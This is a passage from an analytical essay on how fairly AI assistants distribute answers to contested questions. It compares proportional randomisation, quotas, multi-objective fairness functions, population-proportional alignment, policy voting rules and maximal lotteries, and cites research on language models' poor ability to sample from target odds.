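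A better reply is that some people use an assistant every day for years. They may ask hundreds of contested questions, and one-sided answers could balance out over time if the questions are similar enough in importance. But each user gets a separate series of answers. The right mix for one person depends on what that person needs, and there is no obvious reason why it should match how opinion divides across the population.

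Some answers are so private that it is hard to see how they could be collective decisions. Suppose a user asks for a packing list that nobody else will see, and people would disagree only about whether it should include emojis. Thousands of raters may have influenced the list through training, but they have no stake in how it looks. A private answer like this is collective only in that many people took part in shaping it, because the user alone lives with the result.

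Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues come close to this point when they suggest that strong disagreement may justify creating several AI systems, just as a group of diners can split up between restaurants. Private answers are even easier to separate, because one model can follow different instructions for each user. They also warn that splitting up can divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. These are good reasons for caution about systems that act for a whole community, but they hardly apply when one user asks for a packing list.

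Giving everybody a say in a private answer may not change the answer much. Bachmann and colleagues note that a system can affect some stakeholders more than others, so stakeholders may deserve different consideration. For a packing list, the user's preference would outweigh all the others, and the collective decision would be to do what the user wants.

An AI system often does not know what the user wants, so it needs a default. The same default applies to everyone who has not stated a preference, so choosing it is a collective decision even if each answer is private. But the developer makes that choice when setting the policy, not again for each user.

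The Dutch test shows how much the interests of users and parties can differ. A voter whose positions matched those of a neglected party needed accurate advice, and a system that recommended parties at random, each in its fair proportion, would not have helped them. If every voter had received the best match for their views, each party would also have received its fair share of recommendations.

### The public

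A private conversation can affect other people. If a chatbot's answers change how residents vote on car-free streets, everyone in the city lives with the result, including people who have never used the chatbot. The public is much the same group from one answer to the next, and public decisions bind everyone in it. The argument for proportional sharing is therefore stronger for the public than for users, as long as the answers change what people believe and do.

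The mix of answers could matter. Suppose everyone in the 70/30 example asks once, and one in ten of those who receive an answer opposing their own view adopts it.

| Policy | Population moving from A to B | Population moving from B to A | Support for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| A 70% of the time, B 30% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30% |
| A and B equally often | 3.5% | 1.5% | 32% |

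Answering in proportion leaves the balance of opinion unchanged, whereas always answering A reduces support for B and would keep reducing it as long as people kept asking. This gives the public a good reason to care about proportionality, but it assumes that both views are equally persuasive and that the current balance is worth preserving, which anyone campaigning to change people's minds would dispute. If the answers persuade nobody, support for B stays at 30% under all three policies and the public has no stake in the mix of answers.

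The size of the public's stake depends on how many people change their minds, how long the change lasts, and whether they act on it. According to the University of Amsterdam page, the Dutch authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, warned that chatbots may steer voters towards parties that do not share their views. But the test measured only what the chatbots recommended, not how anyone voted.

Even strong evidence that the answers persuade people would not make them quite like a series of film nights, because a million answers may feed into a single city vote on car-free streets. Supporters of B who receive 30% of the answers get a fairer chance to persuade others before the vote, but they may still lose it and get none of the streets.

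### Raters and models that vote for people

Peters's proposal gives the votes to raters, so it matters whether raters can stand in for users. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues distinguish the people an AI system will affect from the smaller group that a developer can ask. They suggest choosing a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do. Instead, developers have often recruited raters through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Bachmann and colleagues observe that stakeholders are typically not the raters.

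A representative sample of raters could show a developer how opinion is divided, but a rater's wins do not make up for a user's losses. Suppose training preserves the 40% share for emojis, and the finished model uses them in casual chats but never in formal documents. A rater who likes emojis and judged both kinds of prompt got their preference about 40% of the time, but a user who likes emojis and only drafts contracts never sees one. Users get the raters' share only if their messages resemble the full mix of training prompts.

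In **virtual democracy**, trained models vote for everyone on every decision, not just for absent voters. Borodin and Lueger present it as a way to hold more votes than people would have time for, and note that people might update their models as their opinions change. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes an early system that drew on about 18 million judgments from 1.3 million Moral Machine participants. Its creators could not fully test it because they did not know what those people would have chosen together. Other researchers have built trial systems for kidney exchanges and food donations. Kidneys and donated food are scarce, which makes them better suited to collective decisions than private answers are.

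Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues propose a similar method for chatbots. For each message, the system would generate many possible answers, simulate how a representative group of people would rate them, and return the winner. Whether the answers minorities prefer ever won would depend on the voting rule.

Researchers often avoid voting separately on each decision by averaging models of each person's priorities into one. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study how to do this without overriding minorities. They represent each person's priorities as an arrow whose direction shows the weight that person gives to each feature of the options. If 70% of the arrows point one way and 30% point the opposite way, the average points the same way as the majority, so the minority loses every comparison.

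Baharav and colleagues instead choose the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. In this example, that direction is 54 degrees from the majority's arrow and 126 degrees from the minority's. If the options vary equally in all directions, the chance that two arrows disagree on a comparison is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The new rule therefore agrees with the majority on 70% of comparisons and with the minority on 30%.

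The rule does this without a lottery or a record of past decisions because the cases differ. In this extreme example, it gives some weight to features that neither group cares about, and because of those features the minority wins some comparisons. If the same question came up every time, such as whether to expand car-free streets, the rule would always give the same answer.

On the original data about self-driving cars, kidneys and food donations, Baharav and colleagues found that people's priorities were similar enough for every method to give everyone far more than their proportional share. They then kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, ordinary averaging then gave the worst-off person 0.3 times their proportional share, while the new rule gave them 3.3 times. That share was small, since each of the 404 people counted as a separate group and deserved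 agreement on only about 0.25% of comparisons.

Even if voters have proportional influence, the decisions can also be unfair to the people who live with them. Someone who never needs a kidney could have a model that votes on every kidney allocation, while a patient waiting for a transplant, who has far more at stake, may have no model.

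## How the unit turns the same randomization into a share or a gamble

A policy that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time can look fair or unfair depending on how an observer evaluates it. The observer can average all the answers and then judge whether the average is fair, or judge each conversation or answer and then average the verdicts. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who train systems to pursue several goals at once, have studied this difference in detail.

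### Averaging first or judging first

In this field, a system collects rewards step by step, with a separate score for each goal or each person. A run is one complete use of the system, such as a journey or a course of medical treatment. The rewards from all its steps add up to a list of totals, G. If one person ends up with 3 and another with 0, then G = (3, 0). A fairness function, u, turns this list into a single number so designers can compare policies. E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

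Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe three places to apply u:

| What u judges | Formula | Name | Matching unit for AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over many runs | u(E[G]) | Scalarised expected returns | Deployed policy |
| Each whole run | E[u(G)] | Expected scalarised returns | Conversation |
| Each step | E[u(R₁) + u(R₂) + …] | Returns of scalarised rewards | Response |

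R₁ and R₂ are the rewards at the first and second steps. The formulas leave out discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight. The last column extends the scheme to AI answers by treating a conversation as a run and a response as a step. All the conversations share one deployed policy, so the average over runs describes that policy.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that shows why the order matters. A system receives one reward per run, and it can either toss a coin for (3, 0) or (0, 3) or choose (1, 1) for certain. The function u multiplies the two numbers. Applying u to the average reward gives the coin toss a score of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the certain option a score of 1. Applying u to each run reverses the ranking, because the coin toss then always scores 0 and the certain option still scores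 1.

Judging each step separately is stricter still. Roijers and colleagues consider rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0), which add up to (3, 3), and a function that penalises distance from (3, 3). The total gets a perfect score of 0, but the scores for the two steps add up to −3.03 because each step gives a reward in only one component.

The order makes no difference if u is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages:

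E[0.7a + 0.3b] = 0.7E[a] + 0.3E[b]

But linear functions are poor at detecting unfairness. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simple sum is higher when one user gets 10 and another gets 0 than when both get 4. A function that favours equality has to be curved, and then the order can matter.

### Which order suits which problem

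Roijers and colleagues recommend judging a policy by its average results if it runs many times and the results accumulate, as when the same user runs it each time. If each run serves a different user, they recommend judging each run separately. In their example, a medical system offers one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next little relief with mild side effects. The average results may look excellent, but both patients are likely to be unhappy.

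The same activity can call for either approach. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a commuter whose employer is flexible about starting times. Early days make up for late ones, so the commuter can plan for a good average. If the employer instead fines people every time they are late, each journey has to go well.

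Mertens and colleagues give a slightly different reason for judging the average, which is that the decision maker mainly cares about aggregate performance. Their example is a company that edits many videos and wants to know its average power use and speed. For an AI company, this reason and the one from Roijers and colleagues lead to different conclusions. The company runs one policy millions of times and sees the aggregate, like the video editor, but each user gets only their own conversations, like the patient. The approach of Roijers and colleagues is more useful for fairness because it considers who receives the results.

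Judging each step makes sense when a single event matters by itself. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car hitting something. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact, and many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent crash.

More than one order can matter in the same problem. A company may care about its average waiting time and also about the few customers who wait so long that they leave terrible reviews. Mertens and colleagues simulated a month of work for three employees who handle toxic substances. Judging each month produced a rota that kept everyone's total dose near the limit. Judging the long-run average protected two employees and overexposed the least experienced one. The numbers are invented, but the simulation shows that judging the average does not guarantee equal treatment, since the result also depends on the shape of u. In this simulation,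 u flattens at high doses, so extra exposure adds little to the penalty for someone already far over the limit.

### A dispute about fairness between users

Researchers still disagree about which order to use when the goal is fairness between people. Fan and colleagues use Nash welfare, the geometric mean of everyone's benefits, which is zero if anybody gets nothing. Suppose a coin toss gives one user 1 and the other 0. Their average benefits are (0.5, 0.5), which gives a Nash welfare of 0.5, but Nash welfare is 0 in every possible run. Fan and colleagues judge each run to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair every time. In their example, they prefer a policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5.

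Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They say that maximising the average of u cannot guarantee fairness because u is not linear, and that designers must apply u to the average instead.

This is hard to accept as a general claim. Fan and colleagues cite a standard result, Jensen's inequality, for concave functions, in which extra benefits count for less as people become better off:

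E[u(G)] ≤ u(E[G])

A policy that scores well run by run must therefore score at least as well on its average. The coin toss shows that a policy can score well on its average but badly run by run. Siddique and colleagues would be right to say that the policy with the best score run by run may not have the best score on its average. A designer who wants the best average therefore has to aim for it directly, which is also easier to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, whereas efficient methods exist for maximizing the Nash welfare of the average.

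When a policy is judged by its average over many runs, the best choice in one run can depend on what happens in the others. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, use a simulated trader who flies from planet A to planet B and back. The trader wants to complete at least 88% of trips as quickly as possible. From B, a direct flight home succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the target. But the direct flight out also succeeds only 90% of the time, so flying direct both ways would complete just 81% of trips. The best policy is to fly out direct and take the slow, safe route home, which makes up for other trips that never reached B. Likewise, a policy that aims to choose option B 30% of the time overall may give one user option B because it gives other users option A.

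### The 70/30 example with three fairness functions

Suppose every supporter of A or B cares about every answer, whoever receives it. If a share q of the answers favours A, each A supporter gets a benefit of q and each B supporter gets a benefit of 1 − q.

A linear function adds up everyone's benefits in proportion to their numbers:

u = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The score rises with q, so the best policy is to answer A every time. This is true whether the designer judges the policy, the conversation or the response.

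A logarithm leads to a different policy:

u = 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

In every 100 people, 70 get an average share of q and the other 30 get 1 − q. Counting each person once, the average logarithm of their shares is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q). This is the logarithm of their Nash welfare, so both measures rank policies in the same order. Its slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero when q = 0.7, so the best policy is exactly 70/30 when the logarithm is applied to average shares.

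| Answers that favour A | Linear score | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Other curved functions recommend other shares. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) covers a whole family of them with a parameter p. The family includes the ordinary average (p = 1), Nash welfare (p = 0) and the benefit of the worst-off person (p = −∞). For the 70/30 example, setting the slope to zero gives:

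q ÷ (1 − q) = (7/3)^(1/(1 − p))

The best share for A is about 84% at p = 0.5, 70% at p = 0 and 60% at p = −1. It approaches 50% as p falls further, because the function gives increasing weight to whichever group does worse. Exact proportionality therefore results from choosing the logarithm (p = 0), and people who care more about the worst-off would choose a more even split.

Applying the same logarithm to a single response gives a very different result. An answer that favours A gives A supporters 1 and B supporters 0, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An answer that favours B has the same score, so by this measure every one-sided answer is unacceptable and a response has to include both views. If people benefit in proportion to the space their view receives, the best response gives 70% of its space to A. But if a user insists on a one-word answer, every policy scores minus infinity,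 so randomizing 70/30 scores no better than always answering A.

Conversations fall between these extremes. Suppose a conversation has ten contested questions, and the system makes a separate 70/30 draw for each. About 2.8% of such conversations contain no B answers at all, which is enough to make the average logarithm minus infinity. Nash welfare is more informative here because it cannot fall below zero:

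| Contested questions in the conversation | Average Nash welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.540 |
| Any number, with exactly 30% B | 0.543 |

The odds are 70/30 in every row. A conversation with one question is a pure gamble, while one with a hundred questions is almost as good as an exact share. u(E[G]) is 0.543 in every row, so judging the average hides this difference.

### How often the system draws

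So far the system has drawn separately for each response, but a developer could also draw once for each user or once for the whole model. Suppose a million users each ask ten contested questions. Three in ten users support B, and the draws don't depend on what users believe.

If n independent draws decide equal numbers of answers, B's share of all the answers has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of:

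√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ n)

The chance that a particular user never receives B depends only on k, the number of independent draws that decide that user's answers:

0.7^k

| Method | Independent draws | Standard deviation of B's overall share | Chance of never receiving B in ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for the whole model | 1 | 0.46 | 70% |
| One draw per user | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 70% |
| One draw per response | 10,000,000 | 0.00015 | 2.8% |
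| Three B answers in every ten | No chance in the total | 0 | 0% |

With one draw for the whole model, the developer picks a view at random and trains the model to favour it in every answer. The expected shares are still 70% and 30%, but B's actual share will be either 0% or 100%. Because u(E[G]) depends only on the expected shares, it gives this method the same score as all the others, even when there are too few draws for the results to match the chances. Mertens and colleagues note that judging the average assumes there is enough time for the expected results to materialise, but a single draw does not allow for this.

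One way to avoid this problem is to treat the entire deployment as a single run. A single draw for the whole deployment then scores very badly, because one side gets nothing. Drawing once per user or once per response scores almost perfectly, because both bring B's actual share very close to 30%. The definition of a run can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula.

With one draw per user, B's overall share will almost certainly be within a quarter of a percentage point of 30%. But about 210,000 of the 300,000 B supporters will never receive an answer that favours B, and the other 90,000 or so will receive only answers that do. The draws produce an accurate share across the population, but each user's ten answers all depend on a single gamble.

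With one draw per response, only about 8,500 B supporters never receive B. The draws help individual users far more than they improve the total, which was already close to 30%. An auditor who looked only at the total would struggle to tell the two methods apart, but would see the difference immediately after grouping the answers by user.

The advantage disappears for a user who asks only one question. That user receives one draw under either method, so the chance of never receiving B is again 70%.

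Many users will fall somewhere between one draw and ten, because answers in the same conversation may not be independent. A model reads its earlier answers before it writes the next one, and it may stick to the view it has already favoured. If r is the correlation between any two of a user's k answers, their average varies as much as the average of this many independent draws:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

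If a user's ten answers have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to fewer than two independent draws. At a correlation of 1, the method is equivalent to one draw per user.

### A fixed quota

A quota of three B answers in every ten guarantees three to anyone who asks all ten questions. The order can still be random, as if the system shuffled seven A cards and three B cards and turned over one for each question. Before the first card is turned over, each position in the pack has a 30% chance of holding a B, just as it would with independent draws, but the user knows that the pack contains exactly three.

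The system has to remember which cards it has dealt, just as the friends choosing between pizza and curry had to remember who had already gotten their choice.

The order of the cards matters as well as the total. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans that give each of two countries 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. Sending each country 10,000 doses a month looks fair at every monthly check, but supplying one country first and then the other looks fair only at the last check. A quota that puts its three B answers at the end of the conversation has the same weakness, because a user who leaves after seven questions gets no B answers.

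A quota also needs a rule about how long to remember. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare three options:

- **No memory.** Alice values a cake at 0.2 and a doughnut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. Each round has one of each. A rule that helps the worse-off person in the current round always gives Alice the doughnut, because then nobody gets less than 0.3. After ten rounds Alice has 5 and Bob has 3.
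- **Full memory.** The system adds up everything each person has received. This corrects the imbalance, but it can also overcorrect. If Bob joins after Alice has been alone for ten rounds, the system may give Bob everything until the totals are equal.
- **Fading memory.** The system multiplies the old total by a number below 1 before adding each new benefit. At 0.9, a benefit from ten rounds ago counts for about 35% of its original value.

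Bob's late arrival shows why it matters whether a record covers one user or a whole group. If an AI system kept one record for all B supporters, it could give B to a newcomer to make up for answers that other people had received. A separate pack for each user avoids this, but a newcomer who asks only one question sees only one card, and with a shuffled pack has a 70% chance of missing B. If the system instead follows the order that Phragmén's rule produced for ten rounds, the first card is always A, so that user is certain to miss B.

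### Whether a model can make the draw itself

These calculations assume that the system produces the intended odds. Language models often don't when given only an instruction to do so. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models in separate requests to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the target for "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum made essentially no difference.

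Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested the 70/30 case. They asked 11 models for a draw in 1,000 separate requests. In eight models, the error in the share was between 0.27 and 0.32, about the error a model would make by always giving the majority option. Only one of the 11 came close enough to 70/30 to pass the statistical test. Newer models may do better, but a developer who writes "answer B 30% of the time" into the instructions could easily end up with a system that always answers A.

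Models match a target distribution better when they can see their earlier draws. When Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 draws in one reply, errors on the 70/30 task fell to 0.16 or less. But the draws were no longer independent, because the models could correct for what they had already written. Yang and Zhang found something similar with ten draws per reply and a target of 15% "1"s. Most of the models they tested usually gave exactly one "1" in ten, much like a quota. Independent draws would produce that result only about 35% of the time.

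Such a quota can be unfair to people who ask only one question. When Yang and Zhang requested two or three draws in one reply, the first draw was still nearly always the more likely option, and only the later draws compensated. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a related bias in which the first and second values in a batch do not follow the target distribution. If a chat assistant behaved like this on contested questions, people who asked once would nearly always receive A, and only those who kept asking would receive B.

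The software that picks each token uses random numbers, but it cannot produce a 70/30 split if the model gives almost all the probability to one answer. Developers can get around this by having ordinary code make the draw and then telling the model which view to favour. Yang and Zhang got correct results when they asked chatbots to generate the numbers with code. Developers can also train the model to spread its probability properly. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on artificial sampling tasks can make models better at this.

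### Who collects enough draws

Independent draws average out only for someone who accumulates many of them. A political party or university with a stake in all ten million answers is almost certain to get close to its intended share. A user gets only the draws from their own questions. With one draw per response, they need to ask 13 contested questions before the chance of never receiving B falls below 1%, and about 80 to have a 95% chance that B's share of their answers is within ten percentage points of 30%.

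A view held by a smaller minority takes much longer to reach a given user. If 5% of people hold a view and the system gives it 5% of the answers, someone who asks ten questions has a 60% chance of never receiving it. It takes 90 questions to bring that chance below 1%. Adding users does not change these odds. If the service grew from a million users to a billion, the standard deviation of the view's overall share would fall to about a thirtieth of its former size, but a person who asked one question would still have a 95% chance of missing the view.

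## The deployed policy as the unit of fairness

Someone who asks one question and misses a minority view has lost a gamble only if that answer was a separate decision. The developer can also be seen as making a single decision when it sets how often the system gives each answer, with each answer only carrying out that decision.

A city budget works this way. If a council spends 70% of its transport money on roads and 30% on cycle paths, the split is the outcome, not the odds in a lottery between drivers and cyclists, and cyclists can count on their 30%. Supporters of B would likewise have their 30% as soon as the developer launched a 70/30 policy. Each random draw would be like a single payment from the budget, and people don't usually see a payment to a road builder as a defeat for cyclists.

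Treating the deployed policy as a single decision avoids some of the difficulties of treating its answers as a series. It requires no record of past turns, and it doesn't matter whether the same users come back. Each new version of the policy is a new decision that can be judged separately.

The developer still has to choose the mixture. Researchers have proposed several rules for this, and under some of them a 70% majority gets its preferred answer every time.

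### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a way to measure how close a policy comes to proportional shares. For each possible answer y_k, they compare the probability that the policy gives it, π(y_k), with the share of people who like it best, w_k:

π(y_k) ÷ w_k ≥ α, for every answer y_k

α is the worst-served group's share of the answers divided by its share of the population. If 70% of people favour A and 30% favour B, and the policy answers A 90% of the time, A gets 1.29 times its share and B gets 0.33 times, so α is 0.33. Answering A 70% of the time gives an α of 1, and always answering A gives 0. Only first choices count, so giving people their second choice does not raise α.

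Standard training can do very badly on this measure. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A and 49.9% prefer B. As with the emojis, the reward model gives A a slightly higher score, so training to maximise that score makes the language model answer A every time. If two people in a thousand changed their minds, the model would answer B every time. Kim and colleagues show that the same thing happens under Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a newer method that looks for a model whose answers no rival model can beat in a majority of comparisons.

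Wojtowicz and colleagues derived a lottery from RLHF, but their result concerns welfare averaged over many different queries, while the result here concerns the answers to a single question. The result here also assumes that training doesn't penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers usually do apply such a penalty, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes the resulting model as a midpoint between the original model and one that always gives the top-scoring answer. B would then keep some probability, but how much would depend on the original training text and the size of the penalty as well as on B's support.

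### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Random dictatorship always scores a perfect 1, because it gives each answer exactly its share of first choices. But Kim and colleagues prove that no method can reproduce it from the data that developers usually collect, which show only how many people prefer one answer to another. Their proof uses two populations choosing among three answers, here called X, Y and Z:

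| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings, best to worst | One third each: X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; Z, X, Y | Two thirds: X, Y, Z; one third: Z, Y, X |
| Prefer X to Y | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer X to Z | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer Y to Z | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Random dictatorship | X 1/3, Y 1/3, Z 1/3 | X 2/3, Y 0, Z 1/3 |

The comparisons are identical, so a developer who has only these totals cannot know whether Y deserves a third of the answers or none. The problem doesn't arise in the 70/30 example, because with two options every comparison reveals a first choice. Developers could avoid it by asking each rater to pick a favourite from the full list, although this takes raters more time when the list is long.

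Kim and colleagues instead work out the largest share of first choices each answer could have. Anyone whose favourite is Y prefers it in every comparison, so Y's share of first choices cannot exceed its worst result. In the table, the limits are 2/3 for X, 1/3 for Y and 1/3 for Z. Dividing each by their total, 4/3, gives a policy of 1/2 X, 1/4 Y and 1/4 Z. Every group in either population then gets at least three quarters of its share, but in the second population a quarter of the answers are Y, which is nobody's favourite.

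The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. With M options, no method that uses only pairwise totals can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share. For 20 options, that limit is 10% of its share.

### Films, colours and a small language model

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They then trained a three-billion-parameter language model on simulated preferences and compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that doesn't use a separate scoring model. The win rate below is how often people prefer the policy's choice to a random film or, in the language tests, to the original model's answer.

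| Test | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 0.77 | 0 |
| Favourite colour, ten options | Proportional | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Favourite colour, ten options | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise, two groups | Proportional | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Level of expertise, two groups | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style, two groups | Proportional | 0.84 | 0.50 |
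| Friendly or unfriendly style, two groups | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |

In the film test, the method gave the worst-served group about half its proportional share, whereas the standard methods left some groups with nothing. However, its win rate was much lower than theirs. Developers can adjust the method gradually from proportional shares towards majority rule, but no setting can fully satisfy both standards.

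The language model did less well. After training, it scored 0.09 on the test with ten colours. Naming every colour equally often would score at least 0.1, because no colour can have more than 100% of the support. In the last two tests, the groups made up 80% and 20% of the simulated population. These tests had only two options, so a perfect score was possible under the theory, but the worse-served group got between a seventh and a half of its share. Kim and colleagues attribute some of this to noise, because they used another model, GPT-4.1, to judge which group each response suited. They call their results initial evidence that the method can scale.

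The method also reduces how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the film test, a group that misreported its rankings to promote its favourite raised that film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF. Under a version of the new method that slightly favoured the majority, the gain was less than 0.1.

### Voting on whole policies

Kim and colleagues set the mixture of answers to each question separately. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, have people vote on an entire policy, which covers what the system might do in every situation.

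A simple way to combine people's views is to score every action for each person and choose the policy with the highest total score. But if one person's scores are all twice as large as everyone else's, that person counts double. A developer who infers the scores from people's behaviour has no common scale for correcting this. Rankings avoid the problem because doubling all of someone's scores doesn't change their ranking.

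There are too many policies to rank one by one, so Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often, in the long run, the system takes each action in each situation. The points form a solid shape with flat sides. A policy's rank for a given person is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies that the person likes less.

For a single question with two answers, the shape is just a line that runs from never answering A to always answering A. An A supporter prefers the 70/30 policy to 70% of the line, and a B supporter prefers it to the other 30%. Four of the rules that Alamdari and colleagues discuss then give three different results:

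| Rule | What it selects | Answers that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The policy that most people rank first | 100% |
| Borda count | The policy with the highest total rank | 100% |
| Maximum quantile | The policy whose lowest rank is highest | 50% |
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group can veto | 70% |

Under the last rule, any x% of the people can veto x% of the policies. With ten voters, each can veto a tenth of the line. The seven A supporters veto everything below 70% A and the three B supporters veto everything above it, which leaves only the 70/30 policy. The rule doesn't require drawing a voter at random or keeping track of turns. The result depends on counting equal stretches of the line as equal numbers of policies, which is a natural choice but not the only one.

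Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules, though not the veto core, on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Neglected warehouses become risky and then have accidents. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse and measured the damage on different scales. Adding up their scores almost ignored one person and produced high inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 0.44. The Borda count and maximum quantile each reduced the coefficient to about 0.02.

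The Borda count gives everything to the majority on the line, but it was fair to the warehouse owners because an inspector can compromise by dividing visits among five warehouses. The simulation also has the same five people throughout, and each benefits from every well-timed visit to their warehouse, whereas most of a chatbot's answers go to people other than any given user.

### Lotteries that give the majority everything

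A rule can use chance and still leave a minority with nothing. *Jackpot!* recommends training models to follow **maximal lotteries**. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the possible answers so that, if you draw one answer from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many people will prefer the first answer as the second.

In the paper's main example, five people name their favourite colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. RLHF favours red, because red never comes last and wins the most comparisons across the five people. The maximal lottery gives blue every time, since a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. A random dictatorship would give blue 60% of the time and red 40%.

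A maximal lottery mixes its answers only when no option beats all the others. Suppose 40% of people rank red first, then blue, then green; 35% rank green, red, blue; and 25% rank blue, green, red. Majorities then prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. The maximal lottery is 30% red, 50% green and 20% blue. Green gets half the answers although only 35% of people rank it first, so even when the lottery mixes its answers, the probabilities do not match the sizes of the groups.

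For the 70/30 question, a maximal lottery always answers A. Its supporters can say as justifiably as Kim and colleagues that they are choosing a fair policy for the whole population, based on majority rule. Treating the policy as the outcome gives no reason to prefer proportional shares.

### How Anthropic's constitution reasons about scale

Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the number of users as a reason for restraint. Askell and colleagues observe that because Claude is "talking with a large number of people at once", nudging people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They also worry about views becoming more alike. That harm would be hard to find in any single answer, since a lean towards A may be harmless in one reply but could narrow public debate if repeated in a million.

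The same concern appears in their advice on acting independently. A model's mistake can recur across many conversations and be harder to correct than one person's error.

The constitution's exercise of imagining 1,000 users also concerns the policy, but the decision depends on the severity of the harm and the benefit to other users as well as the number of people on each side. Askell and colleagues write that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to grant even if most senders mean ill.

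The exercise is also meant to find one good way to respond, and nothing in it suggests that Claude should answer 700 users one way and 300 another. On political topics, Claude's default under the constitution is to give balanced information and be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. Askell and colleagues therefore derive a standard for each answer by considering the whole population.

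They also allow businesses that build on Claude to switch off balanced perspectives, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. The developer therefore only partly decides the mixture that reaches the public. Thousands of businesses can each change part of it, and none of them sees all of it.

### A fair distribution that nobody receives

The main objection to judging the fairness of the policy as a whole is that no user receives its whole distribution of responses. A library that spends 70% of its budget on crime novels and 30% on poetry has divided the money fairly if its readers' tastes are split the same way, because each reader can choose the kind of book they like. If the librarian instead hands every visitor a book at random, the collection is the same, but many visitors get a kind of book they don't want.

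Kim and colleagues' expertise test has this problem. Its two groups were elementary school pupils and PhD students. A perfectly proportional model that ignored who was asking would give some PhD students explanations written for children, when it could have asked them what they already knew.

The overall mixture can hide very large differences in how well a system serves its users. Suppose everyone in the 70/30 example asks once, and exactly 30% of the answers favour B. All three arrangements below have a perfect α of 1 across the population:

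| Who receives the B answers | Users whose answer matches their own view |
|---|---|
| Only B supporters | 100% |
| People chosen at random | 58% |
| Only A supporters | 40% |

The arrangement matters to users. In the third, every B supporter receives A, even though B has its full share of the answers. Still, matching a user's existing view is not always the right aim, and a system that always did so would tell people only what they already thought.

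### The reply from public debate

Defenders of the policy as the unit of fairness can argue that people have a stake in the answers others receive. Someone who receives answer A may later argue with a neighbour who received B. On this view, the public experiences the whole distribution of answers even though no individual user does.

The arithmetic gives this reply some support. Suppose again that one in ten people who receive an answer opposing their view adopts it. Random 70/30 answers then leave support for B at 30%, as do the other two arrangements. When B's share of the answers equals its share of the population, the number of A supporters who receive B equals the number of B supporters who receive A, so equal numbers switch in each direction. The balance of public opinion therefore depends on how many answers favor each view, not on who receives them. This holds only if the two views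 are equally persuasive and both groups are equally likely to ask.

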